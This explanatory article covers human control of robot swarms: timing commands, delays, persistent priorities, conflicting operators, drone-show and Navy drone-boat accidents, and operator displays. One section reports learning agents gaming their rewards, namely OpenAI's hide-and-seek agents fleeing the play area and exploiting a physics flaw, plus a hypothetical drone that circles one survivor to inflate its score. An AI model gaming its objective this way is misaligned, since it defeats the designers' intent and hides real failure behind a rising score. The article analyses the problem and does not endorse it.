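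Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for finding the best waiting time. Sycara, a co-author, describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems, meaning those that settle down and follow fixed linear equations. In one formation experiment, the best time for a command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In another example, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all the robots reached it when the command came later. The team also showed that a swarm can meet some deadlines only if the operator waits. In a 2014 student poster, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Thome demonstrated the effect on small wheeled robots that changed from a square to a line.

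The proof doesn't mean that every command should wait, and it doesn't apply to many swarms. In a flock, each robot's neighbours change as it moves, so the equations change too. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the right direction, and how well they are holding together.

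### Can people learn the right moment?

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to redirect a swarm while it was changing from one shape to another, and compared their timing with the best possible timing. People learned to come close to the best time, and they did better with displays that showed the quantities the robots had to agree on. A swarm changing shape offers few of the visual cues, such as a shared direction of movement, that help people recognise what a group is doing.

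The earlier participants' commands still almost always came before the best time, according to Li, Nam and colleagues in *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*. Their own study tested software that helped people plan a whole sequence of behaviours for ten simulated robots. The software chose the behaviours, but the user had to enter how long each should last, and timing was what people had found difficult. The eleven people who had this aid completed 74% of the maps, compared with 77% for the ten who didn't, and their paths were not significantly shorter. They used it for only about a quarter of their sequences.

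People may learn with experience to wait before giving a swarm its first command. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), operators helped 25 simulated robots gather into one cluster in a walled arena. Most operators could see only what one robot sensed at a time. Three experts from the development team waited an average of 43 seconds before their first command and gathered 85% of the robots. Untrained people with the same restricted view waited 5.6 seconds and gathered 51% in their last trial, not much more than the 42% that gathered without an operator.

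The experts also spent more of their time checking sensors, so the wait alone doesn't explain their success. Untrained people who could see the whole arena waited only 11.5 seconds and gathered 90%. Operators with a good view of the swarm may not need to wait as long to find out what it is doing.

### Delayed commands and predictive displays

A radio delay makes the operator wait and leaves them with out-of-date information. Walker and colleagues tested both effects with 21 people, who each directed 40 simulated robots around a 100 by 100 metre field. The field contained 40 targets, and a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

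The operator could stop the robots, give them a heading or make them keep a suitable distance from their neighbours. Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then corrected it by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. A new heading brought back the errors, so the averaging had to start again.

Everyone tried the task without a delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. With the delay, an operator had to wait 20 seconds to see a command take effect. The predictive display extended each robot's current path to show where it would be by then. If a command was already on its way, the prediction stopped at the moment the robots would start to carry it out.

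| Average per person | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found (p = 0.021). The predictive display recovered about two thirds of the loss, and the remaining difference from the trials without a delay was not significant (p = 0.467). Only 21 people took part, so this result doesn't establish that prediction removes the problem completely.

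Connectivity measures how hard it is to split the network of robots. It rose with the delay, which Walker and colleagues attribute to operators giving fewer commands and leaving the swarm more time to settle. They take this as evidence of neglect benevolence, but the better-connected swarms found fewer targets. Kolling and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that people who gave frequent commands performed worse. The results support this for connectivity, but people gave the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. Because the delay itself affected both the number of commands and the number of targets found, the study can't show how many targets people would have found if they had chosen to wait.

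Operators also didn't always wait to see what a command had done. In the trials with a delay, they waited more than 20 seconds before making the robots adjust their spacing for only 27% of headings without the predictive display and 30% with it. Adjusting the spacing early kept the swarm together but interfered with the averaging, so the robots ended up further from the intended heading. People found about as many targets whether they prioritized keeping the swarm together or getting the heading right.

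Intermittent input can work as well as constant input. In *Controlling the Swarm*, Yu (2026) simulated a swarm in which a few leaders receive commands and robots respond to delayed information about their neighbours, with a different delay for each pair. With the simulation's standard settings, intermittent input did better than constant input and took much less control effort. Adding leaders didn't always help.

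An operator would still need contact with the swarm to change its aim. The leaders in Yu's model already have a target velocity and a built-in pull towards it, which continues when the extra input is off. The input only adds an occasional push.

### When every robot responds to the same report

Robots can also overreact to accurate information if they all receive it at once. Suppose an operator wants five drones in region A and five in region B, but all ten are in A. The drones receive a report that A has too many, so all ten fly to B. They then receive a report that B has too many, and all ten fly back. The group keeps moving between the regions instead of splitting up, even though each drone responds sensibly to the report it receives.

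Moving at random can break this pattern. If each drone in A moves with probability one half, the expected split after one round is 5–5. The split is exactly 5–5 only 25% of the time, but within one drone of it 66% of the time. The probability then has to change with the split. At 6–4 only one drone needs to move, so each of the six in A should move with probability one sixth. At one half, three would move on average and B would have too many.

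Now suppose each report is one round old. After the first round the split is 5–5 on average, but the drones receive the old report of 10–0. Half of those still in A leave, which makes the split 2.5–7.5. The next report shows 5–5, so nobody moves, and the drones don't learn of the mistake until the report after that. The table shows the average number of drones in A, calculated as if each average were the actual count.

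| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respond, current report | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All respond, old report | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Matched probability, current report | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Matched probability, old report | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Half the matched probability, old report | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

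When reports are old, the drones do better if they respond more cautiously. Halving the probabilities slows their first move but nearly eliminates the swings. It also helps if the report counts drones already on their way, much as the predictive display accounted for a command still in transit.

An operator watching the swings could make them worse. At round 2, the map shows too few drones in A, so the operator might naturally raise A's weight. The drones would then carry out that correction on top of their own.

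Robots can divide up tasks without reports. In *Optimized Stochastic Policies for Task Allocation in Swarms of Robots*, Berman, Halasz and colleagues (2009) gave each robot fixed probabilities of leaving one task for another. The designer describes the swarm by the fraction of robots at each task and chooses the rates at which robots should move between tasks. Those rates set each robot's probabilities, so the robots don't need to communicate. The team tested the method on 250 simulated robots that spread out among four buildings to survey their perimeters.

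For two regions, the split settles when the flows in both directions match:

(robots in A) × (probability of leaving A) = (robots in B) × (probability of leaving B)

If A should have three drones for every two in B, a drone in B must be one and a half times as likely to leave as a drone in A. For an even split, the two probabilities are equal. If both are 50%, the average split reaches 5–5 in one round, but about five drones then change places every round for no benefit. If both are 5%, one drone moves every two rounds on average, but the average split takes 22 rounds to come within half a drone of 5–5.

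In *Navigation-based Optimization of Stochastic Strategies for Allocating a Robot Swarm*, Berman, Halász and colleagues therefore looked for rates that redistribute robots quickly but limit traffic once the swarm has settled. They also accounted for the time robots take to travel between sites.

Random movement suits large swarms better than small ones. If the target is an even split, the number of robots in A typically varies by about 1.6 in a group of ten, or 16%, and by about 8 in a group of 250, or 3%. Fixed probabilities also don't change in response to what the robots report, so somebody has to send new probabilities when the priorities change.

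### Commands that stay in force

Many systems keep a command in force until the operator replaces it, so the operator doesn't have to repeat it and the robots can carry on if they temporarily lose contact. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications*, the operator can send one target distribution, watch the rovers converge to it, and use what they do to plan the next one. Having to keep sending input would leave the operator less time to watch.

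The disadvantage is that an outdated priority stays in effect. Suppose the coordinator gives A, B and C weights of 3, 2 and 1, and rescuers get everyone out of A after 20 minutes. If nobody changes the map, the drones spend half of their time over A for the rest of the hour, a total of 200 drone-minutes. The drones are following the map correctly, and the operator's screen may show nothing wrong.

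A designer could make commands expire after a set time, let their weights decay gradually, or ask the operator to confirm them. The table compares these options in the same example. With expiry, the three regions become equally important after 30 minutes. With decay, the part of each weight above 1 halves every 20 minutes. With confirmation, the operator gets a question after 30 minutes and immediately answers it correctly.

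| Rule | Drone-minutes over A from minute 20 to 60, if A is empty | If A still matters |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in force | 200 | 200 |
| Expires | 150 | 150 |
| Decays | 161 | 161 |
| Operator confirms or cancels | 50 | 200 |

Expiry and decay save time if the priority is outdated, but they take the same amount of time away from A if it isn't, so they help only if old priorities are usually wrong. Confirmation does better in both cases because the operator supplies new information, but it takes the operator's attention. With twenty marked regions and a question about each every ten minutes, the operator would have to answer two questions a minute. The designer also has to decide what happens if the operator is busy or out of contact and doesn't answer.

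If all the weights decay towards zero at the same rate, the drones' division of time doesn't change. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which are in the same ratio. The weights have to decay towards some ordinary level instead, such as the weight of an unmarked area. Even then, an operator may not notice the gradual change and may wonder why the drones are leaving a region that is still urgent.

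An expiry time also has to be longer than the swarm takes to settle, or the command will lapse before it has had its effect. It should run from when the operator sent the command, because an order that arrives ten minutes late may already be out of date. If every drone drops the old priority at the same moment, they could all leave A together, so they still need some way to stagger their departures.

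Whether a command should stay in force after the operator loses contact depends on what the command does. The system in Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues keeps a behaviour active after the operator disconnects from a robot, but it blocks disconnection while the robots are in a mode that makes them stop, so the operator can't leave them standing still. A ban on entering a dangerous area, by contrast, should stay in force until somebody lifts it. If it expired because the radio failed, the drones could fly into the area when nobody could call them back.

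## How a group can follow its rules and miss the intent

Any step between what people intend and how the robots behave can fail while the other steps work. Fixing one step usually doesn't fix another, so retraining the robots won't help if an operator pressed the wrong button.

To find the break, an investigator can start with the operator and compare the two ends of each link in turn.

| Broken link | What goes wrong | What to compare | Remedy | Cost |
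|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to command | The operator sends something they didn't mean, or leaves out a condition. | What the operator wanted and the message as sent | A check before the command takes effect | Delay, even in an emergency |
| Command to group objective | Software turns the message into the wrong aim, or into none. | The message and the aim the robots are working towards | A preview of the aim, and a tested default | The operator's attention, and a default that is wrong in some places |
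| Group objective to robot objective | Robots do well by their own rules while the group does badly. | The robots' scores and the group's | Aligned objectives, or more shared information | More communication, or less freedom to move |
| Robot objective to behaviour | A robot can't do what its rule requires. | The planned movement and the measured one | Safety margins and tests in real conditions | Cancelled or slower missions |

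Many of the best-documented field cases come from drone light shows. Show drones fly preset paths, so they aren't strictly swarms, but investigators have published almost second-by-second accounts of their accidents.

### Commands that nobody meant to send

On 21 December 2024, a show of 500 drones in Orlando, Florida, started with the wrong flight paths. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the crew had never sent the file with the final paths. A few drones had not accepted their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet about five minutes before the show. All but two drones then showed green, and the crew removed those two.

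The drones rose unevenly, collided as they moved to their first picture, and fell. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The show was also rotated by 7°, which shifts a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. This brought the virtual fence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

Comparing the intended file with the one on the drones would have revealed the mistake before take-off. The green lights could not show this, because a drone can be in working order and still have the wrong instructions loaded. The operating company has since proposed more time on site and a senior pilot on call to verify each step. Both require time and staff, and the company gave time pressure as a reason for the changes.

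An unintended command also led to an accident in a US Navy test in June 2025. Support boats were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour, and the autonomy software was meant to stay off until they were well out to sea. According to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, published in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock accidentally disabled one drone's safety lock by remote message. In autonomous mode the drone had to keep 80 metres from every other object, so it sped off while still tied to its towboat. The towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

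The accidental message explains why the software was on, but not why it then behaved so badly. A clearance of 80 metres makes sense at sea, but a drone on a short tow rope can't keep that far from the towboat. Whoever wrote the rule left out an exception for towing, probably because it seemed too obvious to state. That omission doesn't explain why the drone later turned back towards the towboat at speed, and Manson writes that the reason remains unclear.

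At the time, the Navy's spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters in August 2025 that both human error and software failures had contributed to the incident.

After the accident, the drone boats got a prominent display of their current mode and a physical button that blocks accidental commands. If somebody has to press the button on each boat, the operator's work again grows with the number of boats, which coarse commands were supposed to avoid.

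### Several operators

The towboat captain was closest to the danger but could not take control of the drone, while the operator who could change its mode was on the dock, out of its path. When several people share a group of robots, the designer has to decide whose commands count, and the robots can follow that rule exactly even if it is a poor one.

Suppose two operators stand at opposite ends of the flooded town. At the same moment, the one in the west orders the drones north and the one in the east orders them south. Drones pass orders on to their neighbours, and each obeys the last order it receives. Those in the west receive "north" first and "south" second, so they fly south, while those in the east receive the orders in reverse and fly north. The group splits in two, with each half obeying the more distant operator.

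If the drones average the two orders instead, north and south cancel out. North and east would give north-east, which neither operator asked for.

Marking each order with the time it was sent prevents the split, because every drone can then keep the later one. However, the drones' clocks have to agree, and an operator may not notice that a colleague has overruled them. If both operators keep correcting the group, it may never settle. Ranking the operators avoids this, but the drones then follow the senior operator even when the junior one has better information. Giving each operator five drones prevents most conflicts, but if one needs seven and the other needs three, the first is two drones short while the other has two it doesn't need.

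Averaging also goes wrong when one operator bans a region that another has given a weight of 3. If the ban counts as 0, the average is 1.5, so the drones treat the banned region as more important than C, which has a weight of 1. The software should instead apply every ban an operator sets, although a mistaken ban then closes the region to everyone until somebody lifts it.

### When a command never becomes an objective

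In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the boats rejected their inputs and idled. They became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report that people could die if nobody corrected the software configuration.

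In August 2025, about two dozen drone boats drifted off California for almost an hour because the Starlink satellite network had failed and operators couldn't reach them, according to Reuters' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026). This incident and the one in May would have looked much the same to an observer on another ship, but a log of received messages would distinguish them. A second radio link might have helped in August, when the boats were out of contact, but not in May, when they received commands and rejected them.

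When robots have no valid command, they follow a default that somebody chose beforehand, and no default is safe everywhere. A boat that stops can block a shipping lane. The show drones in a 2023 accident in Melbourne could hold their position, return to the launch site or land directly below. Holding drains the battery. Only a few drones could safely return at a time, because they couldn't sense one another and would probably have collided if all 500 had come back at once. Landing works over an empty field, but these drones were over a harbour and couldn't float.

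Following a default can also be what the operator would have wanted. On 25 May 2026, 89 drones came down during a show in Sydney. The show's operator, SkyMagic, said an unforeseen change in the radio frequency had made the drones' positions unreliable, so they made emergency landings inside the safety boundary (Australian Aviation, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*). DroneXL (2026) argues that the emergency procedure did its job because the drones hit the water rather than people. That is mostly fair, though a notice from Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB, 2026) mentions collisions with the ground as well as the water, and lists no injuries. The drones abandoned the show they were ordered to fly, but an operator who had to choose would surely put the audience's safety first.

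SkyMagic's account of the cause is still only the company's own, since the investigator had yet to publish its findings.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A controller that learns by trial and error can raise its score in ways its designer never considered. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The hiders got a reward when no seeker could see them. In some early versions, they picked up a box and ran away from the play area forever. This kept them out of sight but wasn't the game the researchers intended, so the researchers added a penalty for leaving. Other hiders used a flaw in the simulated physics to push ramps out through the walls so that seekers couldn't use the ramps to climb over walls.

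The same thing could happen in the flooded town. Suppose drones get one point each time they detect a person. A drone that circles a roof and detects the same person every two minutes earns 10 points in 20 minutes. A drone that searches new streets might find one new person in that time and earn 1 point. Training would therefore favour circling. Perfectly aligning each drone's objective with the group's written score wouldn't help, because circling maximises that score.

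Counting each person only once would remove that reward, but the software must recognise when two sightings are of the same person. If it often fails to recognise somebody from a different angle, the drones can earn points for the same person again by changing angle. Each correction requires more training, and somebody has to notice the unwanted behaviour first. One warning sign is a score that keeps rising while the number of people rescued doesn't.

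Scoring robots individually can also make them less likely to share useful information. In 2009 Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller published an experiment with evolved robots that earned points for staying near a food source. The robots could flash a light, and at first they flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and later generations evolved to approach it. The robots couldn't all fit around the food, so one that attracted others risked losing its place. Over the generations, the robots became less likely to flash near the food. The researchers set up this competition deliberately, but a designer could create it by accident, for instance by scoring each search drone on the survivors it reached before the others.

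### Splitting

When robots lose contact with each other, they can form subgroups that each satisfy the command separately. Suppose ten drones are ordered to keep exactly two of them near a bridge, but they have split into two groups of five. Each group sends two, so four drones end up at the bridge. No drone has broken its rule, because each one counts only the drones it can detect.

Coverage control has the same weakness. Each group of five spreads out as if it were the whole swarm, and the two groups may settle in nearly the same five places. In the approximation for large swarms, cost is inversely proportional to the number of occupied places, so the cost for all ten drones would be about twice what it would be if they coordinated. A flock that splits around an obstacle can also follow its rules, with every drone close to its neighbours and on the right heading, while the two halves are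 a kilometre apart.

To prevent this, designers add a connectivity constraint, a rule that forbids any movement that would break the network apart. One common version uses a matrix L. Its diagonal holds each robot's number of neighbours, and every other entry is −1 if the two robots are linked and 0 if they aren't. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L, written λ₂, is zero if the network is in separate pieces and positive if it is connected. The constraint is

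λ₂ ≥ ε

where ε is a small positive number that the designer chooses.

A base station and nine drones in a line have a λ₂ of 0.098. If their radios reach 1 km, the last drone can be 9 km from the base, but losing any drone in between cuts it off. Closing the line into a loop raises λ₂ to at least 0.38 and gives every drone a second route back, but keeps every drone within 5 km of the base. A designer who set the minimum λ₂, ε, at 0.2 would rule out the line and give up much of the swarm's reach, perhaps without anyone telling the operator.

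The constraint also takes drones away from the search. Suppose A, B and C are each 2 km from the base in different directions. With a radio range of 1 km, each region needs one drone halfway as a relay, which leaves seven of the ten to search. With a range of 500 metres, each region needs three relays, which leaves only one drone to search. Two of the three regions would have no drone to search them, whatever their weights.

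The drones could instead separate and meet at fixed times. If they fly at 10 metres per second and meet every ten minutes, each can go up to 3 km away and still get back in time. All ten can search, but a new order may take ten minutes to reach them. If a drone misses a meeting, the others can't determine whether it crashed, got lost or is following an older order.

### Different facts

Robots that share a priority and a rule may still act differently because they have different information. Suppose the rule is to search the region with the highest remaining weight. A drone that has received word that region A is finished goes to region B, while one that hasn't goes back to A. An operator might conclude that the second drone is ignoring the priority, but it is following the priority with an outdated map.

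Robots can also disagree after receiving the same report. A search with a 37% chance of missing somebody should lower A's weight from 3 to 1.1, which leaves A slightly ahead of C. But reports travel by several routes, and if a drone gets the same one from two neighbours and counts it as two searches, A's weight drops to 0.41, well below C's. That drone would go to C first, while a drone that counted the report once would go to A first.

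If each report has a unique number, drones can ignore copies, but they have to remember which reports they have already used. Drones that exchange only merged maps can't filter out copies this way, because a merged map doesn't show which searches went into it. Waiting until every drone has the same map would remove the disagreement for a while, but one drone out of radio range could hold up the rest.

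Drones can also be wrong about their own positions. Those in the Melbourne show flew as close as about 1.5 metres apart, while ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres. If two drones' errors differ by that much, they can collide even though each one's instruments show it on the correct flight path. The show therefore used a fixed receiver on the ground to correct positions to within centimetres. The whole group then depends on one correction signal, which matters when the radio environment changes, as SkyMagic said it did in Sydney.

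An investigator can distinguish this kind of failure from a badly designed rule by repeating the run in simulation with the same map for every robot. If the group then behaves well, the failure came from the robots' information rather than the rule.

### A broken order of precedence

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, reportedly uses coloured wings to keep a group attacking in order without radio. In an example from The Straits Times, a red drone attacks the most important target and an orange one attacks the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, it attacks the red one's target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead of it may attack out of turn, and the drones following it may go with it.

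The group's objective here is for the drones to act in a set order, while each drone's rule depends on seeing one other drone. Following the rule usually produces the right order, but not when a drone disappears from view, because it could have attacked, crashed or flown behind smoke, and the correct next action is different in each case. A drone acting out of turn also looks the same to its followers as one whose turn has come, so they keep following their rule and the mistake spreads.

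The longer the chain, the more this matters. Let p be the chance that a drone loses sight of its predecessor, independently of the others. The chance that a chain of n drones stays in order is

(1 − p)^(n − 1)

For six drones and a p of 5%, that is 77%. An average of 0.25 drones would act out of turn if each drone that lost its place affected only itself, but the average rises to 0.70, nearly three times as many, if every drone behind it also acts out of turn.

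The evidence for the scheme comes largely from Ukraine. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says only that the drone may be able to swarm, if the Ukrainian reports are true. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* relies on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones, which found visual markings for coordination but no components for operator control. Queue-jumping is therefore a plausible weakness of the design, but there is no published case or measured rate. If it happens, nobody can correct the order in flight because the drones have no control link.

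Robots that can communicate don't have to infer their turn from what they observe. In the flooded town, each drone could carry the full list of regions and announce when it starts and finishes one. A drone that lost sight of its neighbour could still keep track of its own place in the list. But the drones would need a radio network, which can split into disconnected parts or deliver outdated messages.

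### Robots that can't do what their rules require

On 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 show drones ended up in Melbourne's Victoria Harbour. According to ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the main problem was the wind, not the command or the flight paths. Wind speeds over the harbour were more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 15.6 knots.

Each drone's simple rule was to be at certain points at certain times. It had no sensors to avoid other drones, so the group was safe only while every drone kept to its timetable. The pilot's computer flagged any drone more than 0.8 metres from its target position. It flagged 45 within 15 seconds of the first take-off, and more than half of the swarm soon after the drones began to move over the water. This record shows the break, because the drones' actual positions diverged from the planned ones while the plan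 stayed the same.

The pilot then tried to make the swarm hold its position, but the first attempt failed because the pilot hadn't selected any drones. The second, five seconds later, reached every drone still connected. By then some drones had serious errors of their own, and the drones went into different modes. Many held their position as ordered, some tried to return, and others landed where they were, over water. Less than a minute later, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones. Seven of those still connected were trying to continue the show.

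An automatic wind warning would probably have helped more than a better command. The pilot didn't know that the computer displayed the wind speed, and the software gave no alert. The pilot had measured the wind on the ground, where it stayed just under the limit. In a test the night before, strong wind had reduced the flight to ten drones hovering at 10 metres, far below the height of the show. The operating company now sends single drones up first to measure the wind in the show area. It has also added several points at which the crew can call off the launch, which will sometimes mean cancelling a show when a crowd is already waiting.

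Neighbouring robots can turn one robot's failure into a group failure. In a US Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its side and jumped over its deck, as Reuters reported from videos of the crash. Reuters' source blamed human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the added autonomy software. This account points to a failure between the software's plan and the boat's movement, but doesn't identify which program was at fault.

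Behaviour can also change between simulation and hardware, as it did with the drones near Bordeaux, which needed a higher alignment gain outdoors. Automatic design makes this worse, because an optimiser can produce controllers that depend on details found only in the simulator. The hiders that pushed ramps through walls were exploiting an obvious flaw in the simulator, but a controller can also depend on something as small as how quickly a simulated wheel responds.

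AutoMoDe, a design method that Gianpiero Francesca, Mauro Birattari and colleagues published in 2014, limits what the optimiser can exploit. It builds each robot's controller from a short list of prepared behaviours, such as moving towards a light or away from other robots, and conditions for switching between them. The team compared it with an evolved neural network that connected the sensors directly to the wheels. The network scored higher in simulation, but AutoMoDe's controllers did better on real robots, so a designer choosing by simulated score would have picked the wrong method.

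Antoine Ligot and Birattari later reproduced this reversal without robots, by designing controllers in one simulator and testing them in another. The second simulator didn't have to be more complicated than the first, which suggests that the network was fitted too closely to the conditions it was designed in. Testing each design in a second simulator is therefore an easy way to find fragile controllers before anyone builds or flies anything. The drawback of AutoMoDe's approach is that the robots can't do anything outside the prepared list, even if it would work well.

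### A survivor outside the marked region

Suppose an operator has marked region A as the most important place, and five drones are flying over it. One of them detects a person on the roof of a car 300 metres outside the region and flies there. Is this a failure?

Whether the drone was right to leave A depends partly on what the outline around A meant. If it marked a priority, the drone has left for something more important, and the coordinator, whose aim is to find stranded people, would probably approve. The command was incomplete because it didn't mention survivors outside the region. If the outline marked a limit, perhaps because a rescue helicopter was flying low on the other side, the drone has put people in danger. The outline could mean either, so the drone's software can't determine from the command which was intended.

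The effect on A also matters. With k = 2, and if the weights represent where one other missing person might be, there is a 50% chance that this person is in A. With five drones searching A, there is a 4.1% chance that the person is there and the search misses them. With four drones, the chance is 6.8%. An increase of 2.7 percentage points seems acceptable when one drone leaves to help somebody who is definitely in trouble. But all five drones may detect the person on the car. If they all follow the same rule and leave, the chance of missing the person in A rises to 50%, which makes the fifth departure a mistake.

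The first drone may not have needed to leave. It had already found the survivor, and flying closer helps only if it can do something there, such as drop a life jacket or guide a boat. In the simulations for *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, a robot that finds the target keeps exploring for up to 16 seconds while it broadcasts the location to its neighbours, before moving there. A search drone could likewise broadcast the location and keep searching A while rescuers went to the car.

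The operator's reaction may not show whether the robots did what was intended. In that study, 90 people watched robot teams and rated how much they would like to work with them. How competent the robots seemed (standardised effect of 0.92) and how friendly they seemed (0.74) predicted the ratings far better than how fast they finished (0.12). A drone that rushes to a survivor could easily look competent and kind, even if it left somebody else unwatched.

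In most versions of the case, the swarm hasn't failed when the drone leaves, as long as the outline wasn't a limit, the drone could help, and enough others stayed behind. A designer can write those conditions into the rule by letting one drone leave for a confirmed sighting after it has reported the position and its neighbours have confirmed that they are staying. But a drone with no radio contact would then have to stay over A, even with a survivor in view.

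## How an operator can tell whether the group is on course

In the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, drones flew back to their launch area by themselves both when they had finished their job and when they could no longer do it. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a commander trying to work out which returning vehicles had finished and which the exercise's mock enemies had put out of action, while other vehicles were stuck over the launch area. The commander's estimated workload at that moment was the highest in the study.

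Suppose the operator sends all ten drones to region A of the flooded town, and five minutes later three of them are hovering over the river just outside the region. The map shows them only as motionless dots, and there are at least four possible explanations.

| Why the drones are hovering | What would settle it | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| They are waiting for the others to clear the airspace. | Their planned routes lead into A. | Wait |
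| Power lines block every route into A. | The route planner reports that it found no path. | Change the order |
| They have lost track of their own positions. | Their cameras don't show what the map says is below them. | Bring them home |
| They have seen somebody in the water. | The sighting and the picture | Send a boat |

An operator who guesses wrong can make things worse. A new order to drones that were only waiting makes the group start settling again, and an order to hurry would pull the drones away from the person in the water. Watching longer helps only with the first explanation, because the other three could look the same ten minutes later.

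### Showing robots, shapes and reasons

A swarm is transparent if its operator can find out what it is doing, why, and what it will probably do next. *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) defines transparency more simply as how much information the automation gives a person while it is running. But a screen with a thousand moving dots gives the operator a lot of information and may still leave them unsure what the group is doing.

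Showing every robot helps the operator spot faults, which often begin in a single machine. In Adams and colleagues' study, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles on a model of the site. Vehicles on the same task had the same colour, and pointing at one brought up its battery level, radio link and current task. The display marked vehicles that were out of action, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks. With dozens of vehicles moving, the commander apparently still had to work hard to put these details together.

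A display can show the group's shape as an outline or a heat map instead of dots. *Human-Swarm Partnerships* (Steane, Oakes and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people judged two displays of 50 drones, and the heat map scored higher than dots on usability and acceptance. Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose a fault.

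Neither display shows why the swarm behaves as it does. In the site-selection swarms that Cody and colleagues studied, each robot is either uncommitted or favours a particular site. The first robot commits only after fifteen messages in a row support the same site, and undecided robots that meet a committed one then commit too. Until the first robot commits, a group with a clear favourite is still deliberating, and it may look stuck to someone watching only the robots' positions.

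An operator could understand the delay from a count of the robots supporting each site. If each of the four groups of 200 drones in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* were choosing among five sites, six counts per group would be enough, which is 24 numbers in total instead of 800 dots.

According to research that Steane and colleagues cite, people tend to judge a swarm more by its physical characteristics than by its performance. An operator might therefore trust a tidy formation flying to the wrong district more than a ragged one that is on course.

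### Can people recognise and predict what a swarm is doing?

*Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested whether people can pick out a swarm's behaviour when some of the robots don't follow it. Walker's dissertation gives the full results. Seventy-two people watched 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering, flocking or spreading out. At first, half of the robots moved at random. Each correct answer halved the share of organised robots in the next video of that behaviour, and each mistake made the next one easier.

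On average, people still recognised a behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random and only about 300 were following the rules. Gathering was easiest to recognise. People who watched for longer did clearly better only at recognising flocking, probably because the robots take time to settle into a common direction. Several participants said they let their eyes go out of focus and looked for a pattern in the whole group.

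People can recognise a flock when only 15% of its members are flocking, so an operator who recognises one still knows little about how many robots are obeying. People made the most mistakes on videos in which every robot moved at random. This suggests that people sometimes see order where there is none, though the comparison is a little unfair because the real behaviours started at an easy level and pure randomness had no easy version.

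Predicting where a swarm will end up is harder. For Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, people watched a swarm for 30 seconds and drew the outline they expected it to have at the end. The dissertation reports 26 participants and 256 simulated robots. The score was

accuracy = (area inside both outlines) / (area inside either outline)

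where one outline is the person's drawing and the other is the swarm's final shape. A square of the right size that is a third of its width out of place scores 50%.

| Display | Accuracy | Numbers sent per update |
|---|---|---|
| Every robot, with its heading | 50.5% | 768 |
| Centre of the group and two ellipses | 51.2% | 34 |
| A few robots spread through the group | 46.9% | up to 256 |
| A few robots on the group's edge | 45.5% | up to 16 |

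One ellipse enclosed the whole group and another enclosed its middle half. Showing the ellipses worked as well as showing every robot and used less than a twentieth of the data. Prediction accuracy was 66% for spreading out, 43% for gathering and 40% for flocking. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, because the same slip of the finger lowers the score less on a large outline. Accuracy for flocking was only 25% for predictions made in the first 15 seconds, when an operator could best use them.

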